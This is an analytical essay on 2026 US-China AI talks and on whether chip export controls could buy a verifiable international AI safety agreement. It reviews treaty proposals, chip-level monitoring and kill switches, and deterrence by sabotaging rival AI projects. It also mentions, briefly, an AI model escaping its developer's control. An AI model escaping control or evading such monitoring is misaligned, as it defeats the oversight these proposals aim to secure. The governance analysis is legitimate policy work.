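Plans for formal talks on AI between the US and China emerged in July. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls the talks the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The Biden administration held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the days before Xi's state visit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, this first dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The same officials were therefore dealing with AI risks, tariffs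 and minerals, and could have traded concessions on one for concessions on another.

In public, Trump was the more reluctant of the two leaders to limit AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that China was open to some limits.

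Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this list and the American version. The two are almost identical, except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said that China had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

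Neither government explained what would count as an incident. A model escaping its developer's control might count, or the model might have to attack a power grid first. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

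According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. Xinhua's list mentions tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but no chips. The leaders extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and the White House said China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Almost a year after Busan, China had not fully given up its advantage, as American officials were still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

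### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two countries expected to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be more useful than a hotline alone, though it would not oblige anyone to apply them.

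On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. The rule also had domestic causes. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, and Lutnick's department was facing criticism for weak enforcement. Bessent, who was leading the AI talks, also ran the Treasury, which helped write the rule, but he did not publicly offer to relax the controls in return for anything on AI safety.

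After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then gave a narrower version, in which a human must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". Unlike the first version, this one would let a drone choose its own target, provided that a person had ordered the operation.

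The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains neither version. It records Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump's call for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention military AI, guardrails or chips. The leaders may still have agreed on what Bessent described, since such accounts leave a lot out. But this account contains no written Chinese commitment to it, and neither government has announced a way to verify it. President Biden and Xi made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

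On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Did chips bring about the AI talks?

| Date | What the United States did on chips | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Restored design software and promised H20 licences | Faster licences for rare earths and magnets |
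| August 2025 | Arranged to license the H20 for a fee | 15% of revenue, from very few sales |
| October 2025 | Suspended the ownership rule | A one-year suspension of China's October controls |
| December 2025 | Approved the H200 | A promised 25% of sales; no public Chinese commitment |
| May 2026 | No announced change | Talks on AI safety; assurances on minerals |
| September 2026 | No announced change | An AI dialogue and incident channel; coal purchases |
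| November 2026 | Restricted rented chips | Undefined "minimum guardrails"; a reported understanding on military AI |

Pressure over chips may have helped bring China to the talks. China wanted the controls loosened, which gave it a reason to be agreeable on other subjects. Trade officials ran the AI dialogue, so they could have privately linked the chip controls to the AI talks. Washington also tightened its controls just before Shenzhen and still obtained Bessent's reported understanding.

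The other reading is that both governments were worried about AI and bargained separately over chips, minerals and trade. The table fits this reading better. Washington loosened controls four times in 2025 and received no AI commitment. Its AI commitments came in 2026, without any announcement of new access to chips, and by the trade representative's account the subject did not come up in May. Bessent proposed the incident channel, and Xi spoke more warmly than Trump about keeping AI under control, so China may have needed little pressure to agree.

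The timing also supports shared worry as the reason the talks revived in 2026. The release of Mythos can explain why they revived then, but the chip controls can't by themselves, because they had been in force since 2022. The Geneva dialogue and the nuclear agreement of 2024 show that the two governments could agree on modest steps without the US relaxing the controls, though the controls were in force both times.

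Chip controls may still have had an indirect effect. If they helped American developers stay ahead, they also helped create the gap that made Mythos alarming in Beijing, which gave China a reason to talk even though nobody offered it chips for doing so. Asia Times (2026) reports the opposite view from Chinese commentators, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. Both sides could be worried at once, but neither account suggests that chip access would be exchanged for an agreement.

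Records of the private negotiations would be the best evidence of whether chips were part of the bargain. They could show whether American officials offered licences in exchange for a working incident channel, or threatened new controls unless China accepted one. China has little to lose from a hotline with no agreed threshold, so its consent is almost no evidence of pressure. Pressure would be a much better explanation if China made a bigger sacrifice, such as letting outsiders test its best models before release, soon after Washington offered it more memory chips.

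Two dates may help to show sooner which reading is right. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce lapsed and the AI dialogue continued, the dialogue would look independent of the trade bargain. Then, on 17 February, the grace period that lets foreign data centres serve Chinese customers without a licence ends. If China suspended the AI dialogue in response, that would show that Beijing links the dialogue to chip access. If Washington instead granted licences in return for reports on large training runs, it would be openly exchanging access to chips for a safety commitment from China or its companies for the first time.

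## Could a safety agreement be reached in time, and would it last?

Researchers have already drafted plans for controlling dangerous AI through the chip supply chain. Some would offer access to chips as a reward for good behaviour. Others mainly need chips to be scarce and easy to count, so that governments can check on one another. The reward loses its value once a country can make its own chips, but counting can continue as long as the country lets inspectors into its factories and data centres.

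### Chips in return for certified rules

In September 2024 Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that make the best AI chips would refuse to sell large quantities of them to any state that lacked certified rules for its most advanced AI. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance. To qualify, a state might have to make its developers assess the risks before a very large training run, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them.

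Checking compliance would begin with a register of who owns each chip. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one. Inspectors could then audit data centres at random, because a large training run needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal a diversion. Future chips could confirm their location by responding to a coded message, since the response takes longer from further away. They could also be designed to stop working without a regular permission signal.

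The scheme assumes that suppliers will remain few and that chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Belfield thought Chinese substitutes were years if not decades away. That still looks right for EUV machines, which China is unlikely to use commercially before the mid-2030s. It looks less certain for AI chips, since Meituan has trained a large model entirely on Chinese ones. The computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling, so old chips stay useful longer to a government that wants one particular dangerous ability than to a company competing at the frontier.

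Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. But the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

### A limit on both powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, believes that *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would both accept the same limits.

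Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Meituan used for its LongCat model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Within 120 days, every member would place all clusters of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips) in declared facilities under constant monitoring. Someone training in secret on 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

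A cap on computation weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. They would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and better AI chips. Members would enforce that ban through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying, all of which are less reliable than counting chips.

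Each country would have to allow surprise inspections within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. As drafted, either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals, although a veto would arouse suspicion and both governments would still monitor each other through their own intelligence services.

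Only members could buy AI chips from other members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's approval even between members, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave. These rules give other countries a reason to join, but China's main reward would be an assurance that American developers had stopped too. Scher and colleagues rely on the narrow supply chain mainly to make chips easy to track, so their treaty could survive China's growing independence better than Belfield's could, though China would still have to open its own chip factories to monitors. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, and warn that tracking will get harder as more countries learn to make chips.

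### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to break any promise to stop unless they fear the consequences. They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seems close to building AI that it could use to dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals disrupt the project. They might corrupt the training data, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Every government expects this, so none tries to build such AI.

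Under this plan, the threat of sabotage gives each country a reason to accept inspections, so that its rivals can tell an ordinary AI service from a dangerous project. Chips are not offered as a reward for restraint. Chip controls are meant to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting powerful AI. Governments would license sales, record every resale and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that chips stay where their owners say they are. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to urge China to guard its own chips in the same way, so the plan does not need a Western monopoly.

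It does need AI projects to be easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this will last. A project's security would have to stop terrorists from stealing the model while still allowing foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. If developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips, rivals might not notice in time. Barnett and Scher also consider the risk of war high.

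### What could inspectors check, and how soon?

Human inspectors could start verifying an agreement almost at once. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of the less intrusive methods the paper reviews would need years of research.

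One fairly simple method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry answers to users' questions, which are short pieces of text. But a large training run requires chips to exchange huge quantities of data, so the groups could not work together on one efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this method would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the chips.

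Another method attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the work the owner had declared, and it could control which other chips the AI chip connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices and expected good ones to take two to five years.

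These methods depend on the chokepoint to different degrees. Monitoring built into Nvidia's chips would reveal nothing about a data centre full of Huawei chips. Inspectors can count either kind, and engineers could in principle fit a secure processor to either, but only with China's consent.

### How long would the bargain stay open?

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly the time could run out. Suppose that access to foreign chips is worth 100 a year to the target, and that keeping a safety commitment costs it 40 a year. As its own chips improve, the value of access halves every h years. After t years, access is worth

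$$L(t) = 100 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

and it is worth more than the commitment costs until

$$t = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{100}{40}\right) \approx 1.32\,h$$

The bargain stays available for about 4 years if leverage halves every three years, and for about 10.6 years if it halves every eight.

The two sides also need time to negotiate and set up verification. The table subtracts that time, leaving the years in which access to chips would by itself make compliance worthwhile.

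| Preparation | Time needed | Years left, halving every 3 years | Years left, halving every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of talks, then 120 days to declare chips to human inspectors | 1.3 years | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Two years of talks, then two years to add secure processors | 4 years | none | 6.6 |
| Two years of talks, then five years to develop monitoring inside chips | 7 years | none | 3.6 |
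| Talks as long as those for the 1991 START nuclear treaty | 9 years | none | 1.6 |

Belfield notes that the nuclear agency's standard inspection agreement came even later, 13 years after the agency was founded. In the illustration, 13 years would be too long at either speed. Engineers could save time by developing the monitoring equipment while diplomats were still negotiating.

Halving the cost of a commitment also keeps the bargain possible for one more halving period. If reporting AI incidents cost the target 10 a year, access would be worth more than that for about 10 or 27 years. If a strict cap on training cost 80 a year, access would be worth more than that for only about 1 or 2.6 years.

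So far, the target has considered only one year at a time, but a target that looks ahead may refuse a long commitment from the start. Suppose it would lose 40 a year by keeping the commitment, or 800 over 20 years. If leverage halves every three years, access over those 20 years is worth about 430, so the target turns down the deal even though it looks attractive in the first year. At the slower rate, access is worth about 950, and the target gains 150 by signing.

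Even then it might do better to wait. If it expects that in two years it could get the same access for a commitment costing 30 a year, waiting would lose it two years of chips but gain it about 230 over the whole period. China's refusal to buy H200s suggests it is willing to bear a shortage now for more independence later.

Leverage may also decline less steadily than the formula implies. If AI becomes much more useful, each foreign chip could gain value as fast as China's need for foreign chips falls. Leverage might then stay level for years, or even rise.

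### Why a promise may not survive a shift in power

Suppose leverage halves every three years and the two sides agree on a nine-year deal. Over the nine years, the target would gain about 379 from access and lose 360 by complying, so it benefits from signing. After the fourth year, though, it would lose more each year by complying than it gains from access, so it would do better to leave. A government that expects this may refuse to sell the chips, even though both sides would gain if they kept the deal.

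The political scientist James Fearon described this *commitment problem* in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A country that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Fearon's article when they warn that leaders who fear a rival's AI breakthrough may turn to sabotage or attacks on data centres.

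Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two sides can keep adjusting their terms if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts far and fast, the rising side may be unable to offer enough today to make up for what its rival expects to lose. In the illustration, leverage falls by 8 per cent a year in the slower case and 21 per cent in the faster one. An annual review that eased the commitment a little could keep up with the slower decline much more easily.

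The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon found a similar problem between governments and foreign companies, which he called the *obsolescing bargain*. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't take it home, and local engineers learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine. An AI chip delivered to a Chinese data centre is in much the same position, because the buyer could accept inspections, collect its chips and later expel the inspectors.

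The target has reason to worry too. If China slowed its own chip industry in return for foreign chips, it would become more dependent on them, and the United States could then demand more. China could reduce this risk by continuing to build its own chips during the agreement, but that would also make it easier to leave.

### What could keep an agreement going?

Sending China regular replacements for old chips, or renting it computing power, would give it a continuing reason to comply, but both offers lose value as China's own chips improve.

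A benefit unrelated to chips could last longer. Assurance that American developers were obeying a limit might be worth more to China than any number of Nvidia processors. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine a later stage in which several countries supervise the slow development of superintelligence and share what it produces.

Existing monitoring can also make leaving harder, because a country has to expel inspectors or remove equipment in full view of the others. Under the draft treaty, a country leaving would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The other members could use sanctions, sabotage or force against it if they believed it was trying to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues note, and China would be far harder to punish than North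 Korea.

They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could put switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Either arrangement would have to bind both sides equally, because China is already suspicious of hidden switches in the H20 and would be unlikely to accept switches that only Washington controlled.

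Shared interests are the best support for an agreement, because they don't depend on who makes the chips. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical weapons materials because it did not want terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to guarding AI chips and models. Nuclear inspections outlasted the American fuel monopoly partly because other suppliers wanted them too. The United States and China share an interest in stopping terrorists, but it supports only modest commitments. Both governments would agree to ban training larger models only if they feared the technology more than each other.

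### Which comes first, very capable AI or the end of the lever?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote the update expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

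If they are right, American control of chips will still be strong when such AI appears. In the illustration, leverage after one year is still 79 or 92. The difficulty would be reaching an agreement and starting to verify it within months. Within those months, governments could declare their large data centres, admit human inspectors and report incidents, but they could not wait for monitoring to be built into chips.

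Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave this an 80 per cent chance and expected it in 2047 if it comes this century. The median expert said 2050.

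By 2047, leverage in the illustration would have fallen to less than 1 at the faster rate and about 16 at the slower one. China could by then have had commercial EUV machines for a decade. So a commitment obtained with chips today would have to last many years after chips stopped being a reason to keep it.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because AI might do excellent research long before it can do every office job, and a safety agreement might be needed at the earlier date. The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028. The AI Futures Project also had about six more months of evidence, since the forecasting institute polled its panel in April and May.

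Forecasts of short timelines have changed quickly in the past year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), before the much larger change in November. A government can't rely on any one date, so it has reason to start with measures, such as declarations of large data centres, that it could put in place within months and that would still be useful in 20 years.

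The forecasts also affect whether the United States should use its leverage now or hold it in reserve. For deterrence, Fishman advises holding leverage back while dependence grows, but that is difficult when the target is already building substitutes. In the illustration, the United States loses half its leverage by waiting three years at the faster rate and about a quarter at the slower one. Waiting might still be worthwhile if a serious AI accident made China much more willing to accept limits. But by then, developers might already have trained a model that was dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would then have the much harder job of monitoring how people ran the model as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

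### Would either government accept the terms?

An American government that wants to keep China behind in AI will be reluctant to sell it chips, even in exchange for a good safety commitment. As a compromise, the United States could sell China chips with limited links to one another, which would run existing models well but couldn't easily be combined for a large training run. China would get something valuable, and the United States would keep most of its advantage in training. The compromise would protect less of that advantage as AI takes over more AI research, because a country with many chips for running models could then use them to develop better models.

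China also has to believe that the chips will keep coming, and the American reversals over Iran's nuclear agreement and the H20 chip give it reason to doubt that. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo than a licence, and early deliveries would make China less dependent on American promises. China's control of rare earths could also help, because China could restrict minerals again if the United States broke its promise, so each side would have something to lose.

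Some critics think that more pressure would make an agreement less likely, because the United States already has plenty of leverage over China but the two countries lack trust. They argue that controls on goods with so many civilian uses look hostile, and that easing them would restore some goodwill. Supporters of the controls reply that China has no reason to accept a mutual limit if it expects to win the race, and that Washington should not give away its advantage before it gets anything in return. The 2026 summits give each side some support, since the talks on AI continued despite the pressure but produced very little. Small exchanges, each with its own checks, would let Washington test China's intentions without first giving up its whole advantage.

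The United States would have to accept limits of its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that the alternative is worse, and that it would achieve little for the United States to stop alone because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Belfield's agreement would demand less, but American developers would still have to follow the rules their government wanted others to adopt. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it lets some states keep what it forbids to others, and China is powerful enough to refuse unequal terms like these.

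Fishman doubts that Washington will tolerate economic pain for long. In March 2026, after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States eased sanctions on Russian oil to bring down prices and got no concession on Ukraine in return. A president who gives up leverage over Russia when petrol becomes expensive may also drop limits on the AI industry, which drives the stock market.

Scher and colleagues suggest a gradual route for governments that are not ready for a full treaty. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and research on verification. In a second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of this second stage. Advance notice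 of training runs would be a larger step, because American companies would have to let their government tell China before they trained their most powerful models.
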